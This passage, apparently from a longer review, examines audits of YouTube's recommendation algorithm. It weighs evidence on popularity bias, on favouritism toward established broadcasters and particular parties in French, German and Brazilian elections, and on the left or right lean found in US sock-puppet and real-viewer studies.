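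The two audits conflict less than they appear to, because watch time indicates a bot's interests only when it varies with the content. A bot that watches every video for a minute reveals no more about its interests than one that leaves every video after 3 seconds. On the South China Sea, the one subject both audits covered, even selective watching made very little difference.

Broad subjects may have gained more because YouTube has more Shorts about them, or because more titles count as relevant to "Russia" than to a particular war. GPT-4o also controlled the bot and scored the results. If it wrongly classified military parades as relevant to a subject, the bot would watch them for longer, YouTube would recommend more of them, and GPT-4o would count each one as a success. In a check of 100 titles, people agreed with GPT-4o more than 85% of the time, so such errors probably explain only part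 of the gains.

Even the best result was low. A cumulative score of 15.92 is an average of about 0.32 per video on a scale that goes up to 2. A viewer who lingered on every video about Russia would still have had a feed made up mostly of other videos. Dagtas and colleagues didn't report whether those other videos were less popular than before, so selective watching may change the subject of a feed without reducing its bias towards popular videos.

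All three Shorts audits come from the same research centre at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock and use similar software, so they don't independently confirm one another. Like the older audits, they also began every chain without a watch history. Bots without a history got more popular recommendations in Chandio and colleagues' experiments, so the audits probably overstate how popular a regular viewer's recommendations are, and how quickly they leave politics. Less than an hour of selective watching doubled the relevance of recommendations about Russia, and many real viewers have years of watch history.

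## Do recommendations favour large parties and mainstream news?

Videos with large audiences often come from large organisations, so favouring popular videos could also mean favouring big broadcasters and big parties. The audits of YouTube support this more for broadcasters than for parties. For viewers with no watch history, recommendations on news subjects have tended to come from large, established outlets. But the parties and politicians that came up most often in France and Germany were not the ones with the most votes.

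### Cable news and independent channels

In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) sorted nearly 800 political channels into groups. They recorded the recommendations an anonymous viewer got on each type of channel and compared the traffic between groups. The recommendations favoured mainstream media and cable news over independent channels, and also favoured left-leaning or politically neutral channels. They concluded that the recommender steered viewers away from extremist content.

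This result has more than one possible explanation. Cable news channels tend to have large audiences, so a recommender that follows popularity would send people to them whatever the channels' politics. YouTube's policy of promoting authoritative news would have the same effect. The flows suggest that YouTube favoured large outlets over small ones in 2019, but they don't show why it did.

These results also apply only to anonymous viewers, which is McCann's main objection in *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*. Ledwich and Zaitsev doubted that logged-in users would get drastically different recommendations, because they thought it would be odd for YouTube to apply very different criteria. McCann replies that papers by YouTube's engineers list watch history, demographics, time and location among the recommender's inputs.

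Both claims can be true, since a system that applies the same criteria to everyone will still give different results to people with different histories. In Chandio and colleagues' experiments, clearing a bot's history was enough to change how popular its recommendations were. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, which did allow for personalisation, found that YouTube promoted extreme content after far-right viewing. So the tendency to recommend cable news may apply much more to new users than to people with long viewing histories.

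### Three search terms over 47 days

If YouTube favours established outlets because of its news policy, the effect should be stronger for news than for other subjects. Matamoros-Fernández, Gray and colleagues (2021) offer some evidence in *What’s “Up Next”?*. Every day from 7 March to 22 April 2020, they searched YouTube for "coronavirus", "feminism" and "beauty" and took the top 20 results for each, sorted by upload date. They collected the top five recommendations beside each video, then repeated this for the recommended videos, to a depth of three. The requests came from Australia and carried no cookies.

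| Search term | Most recommended channel at all three depths | Channels recommended on more than one day (first step) | Videos recommended on more than one day (first step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus | NBC News | 49.4% | 5.7% |
| Feminism | TEDx Talks | 23.8% | 11.9% |
| Beauty | 5-Minute Crafts | 31.4% | 20% |

YouTube kept recommending the same channels, but the videos changed. An audit limited to videos with an unusual number of recommendations could miss this kind of favouritism, because a broadcaster that uploads many reports a day can get a lot of exposure without any one video being recommended unusually often.

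For "coronavirus", large news organisations filled most of the list. NBC News got 203 recommendations at the first step, followed by Britain's Channel 4 News with 104 and the US cable channel MSNBC with 89. The daily searches could produce up to 4,700 first-step recommendations, so the leading channel's share may have been only about 4%. For "beauty", the top 20 included craft and make-up channels but no mainstream news channels. This difference is consistent with YouTube treating some subjects as news and promoting established outlets for them, but news organisations also publish far more about a pandemic than about make-up, which could explain much of it.

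The channels of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control were missing from the coronavirus recommendations at every depth, although the WHO channel was active at the time. Both had between 100,000 and a million subscribers, while the leading news channels had more than a million. The absence of the two health channels suggests that audience size, or a preference for news reports, mattered more than expertise.

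The most recommended channels for all three terms mostly had over 100,000 subscribers, which puts them among the top 1% on YouTube. Almost all of the most recommended videos had millions of views. However, Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues checked the view counts in February 2021, ten months after the recommendations, so some of those views may have come from the recommendations.

The recommendations for "feminism" show why a channel's size isn't evidence that its videos express majority opinion. TEDx Talks, Fox News and Channel 4 News were among the five most recommended channels at the first step, yet several of the top videos were critical of feminism. Channel 4's video was an interview with Jordan Peterson, a psychologist known for criticising feminism, and one of the TEDx talks was about a feminist coming to terms with the men's rights movement. *The Joe Rogan Experience*, a podcast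 that had also interviewed Peterson, rose from 16th place at the first step to second at the next two. None of the top 20 channels at any step described itself as feminist. The size of the channels didn't determine which side the videos took, but we can't tell whether the videos matched majority opinion without a poll on the questions they discussed.

Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues suggest that a "data void" may be partly responsible, meaning a subject with little good material, where a few committed creators can fill the gap. A data void would favour the side that uploads more, whereas the few-get-richer effect would favour the side with fewer videos, because its supporters all choose the same ones. A count of feminist and anti-feminist uploads would help to decide between these explanations, but the audit does not include one. It also could not observe personalised recommendations,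 which Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues call a significant limitation.

### French news in 2022

A much larger audit seems at first to contradict these results. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) ran over 12,000 sessions between 17 January 2022 and the first round of the French presidential election on 10 April. In each session, a bot using a browser with no history opened YouTube's National News section, picked a video at random, watched for about five minutes, and let autoplay choose four more. The bots watched about 59,000 videos and recorded 1.31 million recommendations shown beside them.

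The researchers labelled the 1,000 most recommended sources by hand. These made up 1.8% of all sources but received 89.6% of the recommendations. The table shows how many recommendations each type received beside the first and fifth videos. "YouTube-native creators" includes politicians with their own channels.

| Type of source | First video | Fifth video | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 96,000 | 74,000 | −23% |
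| Radio | 63,000 | 50,000 | −21% |
| Online news sites | 27,000 | 18,000 | −33% |
| Print press | 24,000 | 8,000 | −67% |
| YouTube-native creators | 51,000 | 65,000 | +27% |

In an audit by Figeac and colleagues, established news outlets received 80% of the labelled recommendations beside the first video and 70% beside the fifth. Figeac and colleagues conclude that YouTube favours native creators over institutional journalism. The decline fits that conclusion, but established outlets still received most of the labelled recommendations. The bots also started in YouTube's news section, where such outlets are presumably common, so some decline was likely as autoplay led them elsewhere. The audit doesn't measure these outlets' share of the available videos, so we can't tell from it whether the recommender as a whole favours them or holds them back.

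Figeac and colleagues also argue that recommendations of television fell less than those of press and radio because television's format suits a video site. Television did fall less than the press, but radio fell slightly less than television.

### French politicians and their voters

The political results cover far fewer videos. Within the native category, Figeac and colleagues gave a political label only to elected officials and other figures with a clear party affiliation. They sorted these into far left, left, centre, right and far right, and labelled unaffiliated or ambiguous cases neutral. A television interview with a minister therefore counts as television, not as content from the minister's party.

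The paper reports 444,116 recommendations for far-left figures, 150,927 for far-right ones, 643 for the centre, 480 for the moderate left and 292 for the moderate right. The first two numbers are probably too high, because they add up to about 595,000, but the whole native category, which should contain all the labelled politicians, received only about 303,000 recommendations. The paper's statistical analysis of political leaning uses about 88,000 far-left recommendations and 15,000 far-right ones, and these smaller counts fit the total of 1.31 million. In both sets of counts, far-left figures received many more recommendations than far-right ones, and everyone else received almost none.

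The next table compares the smaller counts with the first-round vote for the four leading candidates: Jean-Luc Mélenchon (far left), Marine Le Pen and Éric Zemmour (far right), and President Emmanuel Macron (centre).

| Position | Share of votes | Share of recommendations with a party position | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 22% | 85% | 3.9 |
| Far right | 30% | 14% | 0.5 |
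| Centre | 28% | 0.3% | 0.01 |

The far left's share of recommendations was almost four times its share of the vote, while the far right's was about half. The paper's larger totals would give ratios of 3.4 and 0.8. Relative to votes, only the far left gained disproportionate visibility, although Figeac and colleagues describe both extremes as doing so. The comparison is rough because the labels also cover politicians who weren't candidates, such as the far-right Florian Philippot, but the gaps are too large for a few minor figures to explain.

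Macron, who won the first round, belonged to the group with the smallest ratio in the table. This is strong evidence that YouTube's recommendations don't simply favour politicians in proportion to their electoral support, but much weaker evidence that the recommender itself disadvantaged the centre. If far-left politicians had uploaded 85% of the French politicians' videos on YouTube, their share of recommendations would exactly match their share of uploads. Figeac and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the recommendations reflect, transform or amplify the supply of videos.

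The choice of sources may also have widened the gaps. The 1,000 most recommended sources included only two centrist channels and five from the moderate left. If one party had a single channel with 50,000 recommendations and another had 100 channels with 500 each, their exposure would be equal, but a cutoff above 500 would remove the second party from the results. The unlabelled sources received about a tenth of all recommendations, so they could account for many times more centrist recommendations than the 334 that the analysis counted.

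Figeac and colleagues think that confrontational videos did well because they attract engagement, but the audit did not test this. A simpler explanation for Mélenchon's prominence may be that he had built a large audience on YouTube. A recommender that follows popularity on the platform would then favour him even if other politicians had more voters, which would be popularity bias but not a preference for large parties.

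Far-left and far-right figures already dominated the recommendations beside the first video, and following autoplay didn't increase their dominance much. After a far-left video, the odds that a recommendation would come from a far-left figure were about seven times the baseline. For the far right, they were about 14 times the baseline. The estimates for the centre and moderate left were far higher, but those groups had so few channels that the estimates may reflect little more than YouTube's tendency to recommend more videos from the same channel.

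### The 2025 German election

A University of Potsdam study, *Digitalisiert, politisiert, polarisiert?* ("Digitised, politicised, polarised?"; Verwiebe, Philipp and colleagues, 2025), audited social media during the next German election campaign, using accounts with histories instead of fresh browsers. The researchers created 268 profiles of people aged 21 to 25 on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X. The profiles were active for about an hour a day from 22 January to election day on 23 February 2025, and collected about 2.6 million posts.

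Each profile had a list of keywords, such as "democracy", "migration" or "comedy". On the video platforms, when a video's description matched a keyword, the profile watched it for up to two minutes and liked it a quarter of the time. Forty-five profiles had no political interests, and 120 had general ones, such as the election. Smaller groups followed particular issues or had left-wing or right-wing interests.

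Eighty of the profiles were on YouTube, where the study focused on Shorts. They collected 510,364 posts, of which 1.5% were connected to politics and only 1,979, or about 0.4%, had a party's hashtag. The table compares the hashtags with the national vote.

| Party | Share of party hashtags on YouTube | Share of votes | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | about 44% | 20.8% | 2.1 |
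| CDU/CSU (centre right) | about 20% | 28.5% | 0.7 |
| SPD (centre left) | about 20% | 16.4% | 1.2 |
| The Left | about 1% | 8.8% | 0.1 |
| BSW (a breakaway from The Left) | about 1% | 5.0% | 0.2 |
| FDP (liberal) | about 1% | 4.3% | 0.2 |

The AfD came second in the election but had more than twice as many hashtags as the winner, the CDU/CSU. The profiles took an average of about 270 minutes to get their first YouTube video with an AfD hashtag, compared with nearly 640 for The Left. The three smallest parties in the table all did badly, so size may have had some effect, but it doesn't explain why the AfD was so far ahead of the CDU/CSU.

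The Left's result depends heavily on the baseline. The profiles imitated young adults, and a quarter of voters aged 18 to 24 chose The Left, more than chose any other party. Measured against that share, its ratio on YouTube is only 0.04. According to the study's foreword, young people's votes mirrored the balance of power on social media. But on YouTube, the party they favoured most was almost absent.

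A hashtag doesn't show which side a video takes, though. A news programme or an opponent of the AfD can also use #afd, just as Democratic channels on TikTok used hashtags naming Donald Trump. The 44% therefore measures how often hashtags named the AfD. With fewer than 2,000 such posts, a few videos that reached many profiles could also have greatly affected the shares.

In the best-known part of this study, Verwiebe and colleagues compared each party's share of uploads from official party accounts on TikTok with its share of the party videos in users' feeds. The Left had 9.7% of uploads but 27.6% of feed videos, and the AfD had 21.5% of uploads and 37.4% of feed videos. The SPD had 24.1% of uploads but only 14.1% of feed videos. These figures can't be applied to YouTube. For example, the Left's share of party hashtags was about 12% on TikTok but only about 1% on YouTube.

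Jensen, Schrödel and Freihse (2025) argue in *Democracy in the feed?*, a policy brief based on the study, that social media algorithms give disproportionate visibility to parties on the fringes, which they define as The Left, BSW and the AfD. All three were more visible on TikTok than their share of uploads would suggest, but two of them were among the parties that appeared least on YouTube.

In the TikTok data, 2,764 of the AfD's 3,181 appearances from official accounts (87%) came from the account of Alice Weidel, one of the party's leaders. As with Mélenchon in France, a ratio for the whole party may mostly reflect one politician's following.

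There is still no matching upload baseline for YouTube. Goldmedia's *Sonderanalyse* ("special analysis", 2025) examined the videos that parties and politicians posted on four platforms, including YouTube, during the same campaign, so researchers could probably build one for official accounts. They would still need to identify the official videos in the YouTube feeds, because the hashtags also cover videos from other accounts.

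Democracy Reporting International's *Political Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* reviews audits of the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, but none of them covered YouTube. The review concludes that feeds tended to show right-leaning content even to users who had given little or no sign of their politics. The effect was marked on X, visible on TikTok and weak on Instagram.

### One broadcaster in Brazil

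The clearest case of YouTube favouring a single outlet comes from Brazil's 2022 election, in which the left-wing Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva narrowly beat the far-right president, Jair Bolsonaro. In *Recommending instead of taking down*, Santini, Salles and Mattos (2023) opened YouTube's homepage 205 times as a new Brazilian user, with a clean browser and a random location in the country, and recorded which news sources appeared and which came first.

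Jovem Pan, a conservative media group that supported Bolsonaro, appeared in 87.8% of the visits. CNN Brasil came second with 61%. Left-wing channels came first among news sources only once.

| Period | Visits in which Jovem Pan appeared | Visits in which it was the first news source |
|---|---|---|
| 23–30 August | 77.8% | 55.6% |
| 15–24 September | 55.2% | 35% |
| Campaign for the second round | 95.2% | 64.8% |
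| All visits | 87.8% | 53.1% |

A national newspaper published the first results on 13 September, and Santini and colleagues attribute the fall that followed to the publicity. They may be right, but the August figures come from only 18 visits, so some of the difference could be chance. The later rise is less likely to be chance, because the great majority of the visits took place after the newspaper report.

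Jovem Pan might have appeared so often just because it uploads a lot. Santini and colleagues address this by comparing Jovem Pan with CNN Brasil, which also broadcasts news around the clock and puts everything on YouTube for free. The comparison makes a large difference in the number of uploads less likely, but doesn't measure it. Jovem Pan also has more than 40 channels on YouTube, and the homepage recommended videos from 12 of them. If the group publishes the same programme on several channels, that programme has several chances to be recommended.

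Popularity is another possible explanation. Those 12 channels had a combined 23 million subscriptions and 10 billion views, while Jovem Pan's cable channel had a very small audience, so the recommendations matched the group's size on YouTube much better than its size on television. YouTube's news policy may also have favoured the group, since YouTube had named Jovem Pan as an example of a reliable source in 2019, alongside CNN and *The Guardian*.

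Santini and colleagues suspect that commercial interests influenced the recommendations. Google had trained Jovem Pan's staff, presented the group as a success story and, according to news reports, provided US$300,000 in funding. The audit provides no evidence that this relationship affected the recommendations. In November 2022, after the election, YouTube stopped all Jovem Pan channels from earning advertising money because they had repeatedly broken its rules.

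Jovem Pan backed the losing candidate, so favouring it didn't mean favouring the majority's choice. But the vote was so close that a recommender could hardly have followed the majority even if YouTube had designed it to. The French and German elections are also weak tests, because no party or first-round candidate came near half the vote. A country where one party or group clearly outnumbers all the others would be a better test, as long as the audit also counted what each side uploaded.

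### Should the law favour public broadcasters?

The UK government has considered requiring a preference for large outlets. In *This proposal has YouTube worried about its recommendation algorithm*, Sood (2026) reports that the government may introduce rules to give news from public service broadcasters, including the BBC, ITV, Channel 4 and Channel 5, more prominence on YouTube and TikTok, particularly during elections and emergencies. When the article appeared on 6 July, the government had not decided, and a public consultation was open until 31 August 2026.

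YouTube emailed its creators to warn them about the proposal. It said it might have to promote certain broadcasters ahead of other videos, regardless of what its recommender predicted people would watch. It argued that this would make the homepage less personal and could reduce creators' reach.

YouTube already promotes news sources that it considers authoritative, so the dispute is partly about who chooses them. The objection instead treats the recommender's predictions as a fair starting point from which the law would depart. The company's choices can go wrong. In Brazil, YouTube named a group as reliable and later penalised it for breaking the rules. A public list would at least let voters see which outlets benefit, but it would also give those outlets an advantage that doesn't depend on popularity, so a new competitor couldn't win it by attracting viewers.

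The effect would also depend on where the rule applied. In the French audit, established outlets were most prominent beside the first video and became less prominent as autoplay continued. If British recommendations behave the same way, a rule that covered only the homepage would help broadcasters where they are probably already prominent and do little for them in later autoplayed videos.

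## Do recommendations follow the viewer's politics or the majority's?

Many of the audits described so far used browsers with no history. The recommender can use a regular viewer's history as a clue to their politics, so popularity might shape what newcomers see while regular viewers mostly get videos that match their own views.

Several US audits disagree about how much a viewer's politics affects YouTube's recommendations and about whether those recommendations lean left or right. None of them compared the recommendations with majority opinion.

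### Histories from one side

The largest audit found that a partisan watch history strongly affects the homepage. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 sock puppets. Each watched 100 videos from one of five groups, ranging from very left to very right, for 30 seconds per video. The researchers then recorded each sock puppet's homepage and followed its "up next" recommendations for 20 steps.

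| History | First homepage video on the same side | First homepage video on the opposite side | First eight videos on the same side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very left | 77% | 16.2% | 57.2% |
| Very right | 81.7% | 8.3% | 68.7% |

If only videos from the same end of the scale count as matches, the first recommendation matched the viewing history 58.0% of the time for the very left and 65.5% for the very right. The match was weaker across the first eight videos. Haroon and colleagues suggest that trending or popular videos, which YouTube shows to everyone, take up some of the homepage. If so, what is popular with other viewers still affects a committed partisan's recommendations, but the researchers didn't identify which videos were there for that reason.

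The recommender also matched the viewer's political leaning, not only the channel they watched. Sock puppets that watched only Fox News got right-leaning videos as their first recommendation almost every time, but only 21 of their 176 homepage recommendations came from Fox News. For the left-leaning channel MSNBC, 23 of 184 homepage recommendations came from the channel itself.

Several results leaned right. Sock puppets with a centrist history got a right or very right video as their first recommendation 44.4% of the time and a centrist one 30.1% of the time. A few dozen others watched a mix of 40% very left, 20% centre and 40% very right videos, and their homepages leaned heavily right. Following "up next" recommendations for 20 steps raised the share of very right videos for very right sock puppets by 37%, while very left sock puppets had no comparable increase. The videos themselves became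 barely more extreme.

These results depend on where the scale puts its midpoint. Haroon and colleagues looked up who had tweeted each video, then counted how many well-known left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) figures those people followed:

slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

Suppose ten liberals and ten conservatives tweet a video. Each liberal follows two of the left-wing figures and each conservative follows three of the right-wing ones, so L is 20 and R is 30. The video's slant is +0.2, which counts as right, even though equal numbers of liberals and conservatives shared it. The researchers checked their scores against human judgements, which makes a large error of this kind less likely. But they did not compare the recommendations with the number of left and right videos available or with those videos' view counts, so popularity could still explain the lean.

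### Real viewers with fixed instructions

Audits with real viewers found much weaker effects. In *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, a working paper, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2022) reported that YouTube's recommendations put people in mild echo chambers, in which liberals saw slightly more liberal videos and conservatives slightly more conservative ones. In autumn 2020, as the researchers explain in Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, 527 YouTube users opened one of 25 assigned videos in their own accounts, then clicked the recommendation in the same assigned position, such as the third, 20 times in a row.

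The difference between liberals and conservatives was statistically significant but very small. Only 14 of the 527 participants ended up with recommendations that were both extreme and narrow in range. A larger effect was a slight shift to the right in recommendations, whatever the participant's politics.

The published version drops the claim that the recommender creates the echo chambers. In *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) report on 1,639 users from the same autumn, some of whom chose their own videos while others followed fixed instructions. Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations than other people, but only among those who chose their own videos. The working paper had compared liberals, moderates and conservatives, rather than Republicans with everyone else, which may account for part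 of the change.

In both groups, the politics of the current video strongly predicted the politics of the next recommendations. The last two videos had the most influence, and earlier ones soon stopped mattering. Recommendations shown beside a video therefore seem to depend more on what the viewer is watching than on who the viewer is.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Haroon and colleagues' results. Their strongest evidence comes from the homepage, where YouTube has no current video to match. Their sock puppets had also watched only political videos, whereas a typical Republican has probably watched far more music, sport and how-to videos than political ones.

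The shift to the right is harder to interpret. If people with different politics all end up with similar recommendations, a pull towards popular videos is one possible reason. According to the blog post *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026), the researchers suggest that YouTube may have more conservative videos, or that these videos may have stronger engagement signals, such as views and watch time. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations from a bias towards conservative content in the recommender itself.

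The scoring method might also contribute. Brown and colleagues used videos shared in 1,230 political forums on Reddit to train a language model to predict a video's politics from its title, tags and description. The model scored every video that participants saw, including entertainment. If entertainment tended to score as slightly conservative, recommendations that drifted from politics towards entertainment, and so towards majority taste, would look as if they were moving to the right and into a narrower range of opinion. Recalculating the trend with political videos alone would test this.

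### A lean to the left

Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, reached the opposite conclusion about YouTube's lean. They ran 360 new accounts on Android phones that connected through the United States between 13 December 2022 and 3 January 2023. They used six political groups: far left, left, centre, "anti-woke" (channels defined mainly by opposition to progressive movements), right and far right.

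They first recorded the homepages of 272 accounts that had watched nothing. Only 3% of the recommendations were in YouTube's "News & Politics" category. Of these, 51% were from the centre, 42% from the left and 6% from the right. This split is based on only about 160 recommendations.

Each account then watched 30 videos from one group, followed by 30 from another. Ibrahim and colleagues counted how many videos it took for the second group to overtake the first on the homepage and stay ahead.

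| Change in viewing | Videos needed |
|---|---|
| Far right to far left | 2 |
| Far left to far right | 29 |
| Right to left | 1 |
| Left to right | Not reached after 30 |

In the last stage, the accounts watched whatever was first on the homepage, 30 times in a row. They tended to end up in the centre, and the left had the next strongest pull.

Popularity might explain some of the lean towards the left. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the new accounts' recommendations with the number of videos in each group and found that left-leaning videos were overrepresented. But left-leaning videos had the most views of any group, so using views as the baseline would lower their amplification ratio. The left group included late-night talk shows, and accounts that watched left-leaning videos got many recommendations in YouTube's entertainment and comedy categories. Some of the lean could therefore reflect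 majority taste for comedy.

Popularity doesn't explain the stronger pull away from the far right. Far-right videos outnumbered far-left ones and had more views, so ranking by popularity should have favoured them. YouTube's policy against borderline content is a more likely cause. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether misinformation could be responsible by comparing video titles and transcripts with 17,689 false headlines, and found few matches in any group. But videos can come close to breaking YouTube's rules without repeating a known false headline, so this check doesn't rule out the policy.

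### Why the audits disagree

| | Brown and colleagues | Haroon and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Autumn 2020 | Before August 2022 | December 2022 to January 2023 |
| Viewers | Real people in their own accounts | Browsers without accounts | New accounts on phones |
| Recommendations | Beside videos | Homepage and "up next" | Homepage |
| Basis for political labels | Reddit forums | Twitter users who shared the video | The video's channel |
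| Main evidence of a lean | Movement over successive clicks | Results for centrist and balanced histories | Comparison with uploads, and speed of change |
| Direction | Right | Right | Left |

The same recommendations can count as left- or right-leaning, depending on how bias is defined. Haroon and colleagues mainly compared right-leaning recommendations with left-leaning ones, while Ibrahim and colleagues also compared recommendations with uploads. A homepage could show more right-leaning than left-leaning videos and still favour the left, if right-leaning videos made up an even larger share of uploads.

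How the audits labelled videos may matter just as much. Ibrahim and colleagues classed every video on a left-leaning channel as left-leaning. Haroon and colleagues might have classed some of the same videos as centrist or even right-leaning, depending on who tweeted them. The two audits also trained their accounts on different videos. Ibrahim and colleagues were more likely to select videos with more views, while Haroon and colleagues sampled at random from collections by politicians, news outlets and commentators.

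YouTube may also have changed its recommender between the audits. A passing news event is less likely to explain the difference between the far left and far right, because Ibrahim and colleagues repeated that comparison six months later and got a similar result.

Haroon et al. and Ibrahim et al. both published their data, so other researchers could score the same set of recommendations with both methods. If the direction of the measured political bias changed with the labels, the labels could explain the studies' different results without any change in YouTube.

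### What viewers would have watched anyway

Even a strong match between a viewer's politics and their recommendations doesn't show that the recommender changes what they watch. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021) studied the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. News made up about 11% of what they watched on YouTube, and most of it came from mainstream sources in the centre or on the left. About 0.05% of users mainly watched far-right channels.

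The records show which page a person visited just before each video. The next table combines views that followed the YouTube homepage with views that followed another video, since a recommendation could have led to either kind.

| Type of channel | Views that followed the homepage or another video |
|---|---|
| Left | 51% |
| Anti-woke | 51% |
| Right | 45% |
| Far right | 44% |
| Centre | 41% |
| Far left | 37% |

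The left had the largest audience and the far left the smallest, so the pattern loosely fits a popularity bias. The centre doesn't fit, though, because it had a large audience but one of the lowest shares. Some of these views also didn't come from recommendations, since people can click on a subscription from the homepage.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no increase in far-right viewing towards the end of long sessions. All six types of political channel took up a smaller share of longer sessions. This is consistent with a drift towards entertainment, but people who like entertainment may watch for longer. Viewers of far-right channels were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites, which suggests that they already had these preferences when they came to YouTube.

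Because the records didn't include recommendations that people ignored, the researchers later used replay bots. For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023), they chose 125 viewing histories, 93 of them with substantial far-right viewing and the rest centrist. Four bots with accounts first watched the same 60 videos as the real person. One then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the others took the first video in the sidebar, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video each time. The main comparison was:

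viewer's preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the bot watched by following recommendations

On this scale, higher numbers are further right. A positive result means the person's own choices were further right than the recommendations. The estimates were 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the first sidebar video and 0.016 for random sidebar videos. The homepage difference is a little over half a standard deviation (0.08). The difference was small for centrists and largest for those who watched the most far-right material. A separate experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results, so the recommender moved both sides towards the middle.

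The middle of this scale isn't necessarily majority opinion. The scores cover about 7.5 million channels, many of which presumably have little to do with politics. If a bot moved from a far-right commentator to a cookery channel with a neutral score, its viewing would look more moderate even though it had seen no centrist politics. The pull towards the middle could therefore be partly a pull towards popular channels that aren't political.

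Unlike the crawls in earlier sections, the experiment also allows a comparison between the popularity of recommended videos and that of the videos the same person chose. Hosseinmardi and colleagues repeated the analysis with a popularity score based on views, likes and comments, and found no consistent effect in either direction. This is the best evidence here against a general popularity bias relative to viewers' own preferences, at least for people with established viewing histories.

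The study isn't conclusive. Far-right viewers made up a much larger share of the sample than of the public, although the researchers weighted their main results to correct for this. Participants watched their videos between October 2021 and December 2022, but the bots ran in early 2023, so videos watched a year earlier had extra time to collect views. This could hide a tendency to recommend more popular videos. Earlier recommendations may also have shaped what participants chose to watch.

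Another experiment tested how quickly recommendations changed when bots with far-right histories switched to videos that a centrist person had watched. After about 30 of these videos, far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar, whether the bots had started with 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones, and it changed more slowly for bots with the longer history. The homepage is therefore more likely than the sidebar to reflect a viewer's long-term politics over the current video or the majority's politics.

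Subscriptions could make that influence last longer. Hosseinmardi and colleagues subscribed some far-right bots to the person's three most visited channels and got very similar results. But real viewers may subscribe to dozens of channels. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), which studied real viewers' recommendations, treats subscriptions as important enough to analyse separately.

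### Clues from outside political viewing

YouTube may also learn about a viewer's interests from other websites. Many news sites use Google services, including advertising and analytics tools, that can record visits. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, are testing whether these visits affect recommendations. Their sock puppets first watch one sports video. Then, each day for five days, they read news articles on other sites and return to the YouTube homepage. Some use Chrome, which allows tracking by default, and others use Brave, which blocks it.

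Chouaki and colleagues' first results come from 100 sock puppets. In Chrome, the recommended videos became slightly more similar to claims that fact-checkers had rated false, by 0.0134 on a scale where identical texts score 1, but there was no increase in Brave. The researchers haven't yet measured whether the recommendations moved left or right.

The increase is very small and may not mean more misinformation. An accurate report about vaccines can resemble a false claim about them because both use similar words. If reading news led YouTube to recommend more news, the score could rise even if none of the videos were false. The browsers also differ in ways other than tracking. Still, the experiment suggests that a browser that has never opened YouTube may not give other audits a true cold start if it has visited news sites.

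Non-political viewing on YouTube can affect political recommendations too. For *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (2026), Tan, Zhang and colleagues created 80 "male-coded" accounts that mostly watched videos about cars, sport and gaming, and 80 "female-coded" ones that mostly watched how-to, style and "People & Blogs" videos. In both groups, 20% of the videos watched were news and politics. The table shows the last 50 of 150 steps.

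| Average share | Female-coded accounts | Male-coded accounts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics among all recommendations | 17.2% | 13.4% | below 0.01 |
| Neutral videos among political recommendations | 70.9% | 63.3% | 0.02 |
| Left-leaning videos among political recommendations | 18.0% | 22.9% | 0.07 |
| Right-leaning videos among political recommendations | 12.5% | 11.5% | 0.50 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were the same. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the female-coded accounts got more neutral content, but the differences in left- and right-leaning content could be due to chance. The finding on neutral content is also uncertain, because Tan and colleagues made many comparisons and the three political shares for female-coded accounts add up to 101.4%.

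These accounts represent viewing habits, not women and men. "People & Blogs" is an especially loose sign of gender, because Ibrahim and colleagues also found many popular anti-woke podcasts there, including Joe Rogan's. Still, the audit suggests that two people who watch the same amount of politics can get different political recommendations because of their hobbies. The recommender may be following what other car enthusiasts or home cooks watch, which is a smaller crowd than the national majority. Neutral content isn't necessarily majority-aligned, because most people may hold a firm opinion on the question a neutral video discusses.

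### Why left against right is a poor test

The United States is so evenly divided between left and right that even a strong preference for the majority would be hard to detect. Suppose the split is 51% to 49%. A recommender that matched these shares would give the majority 51% of recommendations. One that recommended each side in proportion to the square of its share, like the steeper rule in the earlier feedback example, would give the majority 52%. An audit would need about 20,000 independent recommendations for an 80% chance of telling the two apart, and even small labelling errors could hide the difference.

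If 80% of people supported one side, the same two recommenders would give it 80% and 94% of recommendations. About 50 independent recommendations would be enough to tell them apart. In practice, an audit would need more in both cases, because recommendations to the same account tend to be similar.

A left–right score can also miss differences on single issues. Bisbee, Brown and colleagues (2022) found in *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden* that, among 361 users, those most sceptical about the 2020 election got three times as many recommendations related to election fraud as the least sceptical. The numbers were small. Washington Square News' *YouTube recommends more election fraud videos to skeptics, NYU study finds* (2022) reports about eight extra videos in some 400 recommendations, which implies roughly 12 for the most sceptical users and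 four for the least.

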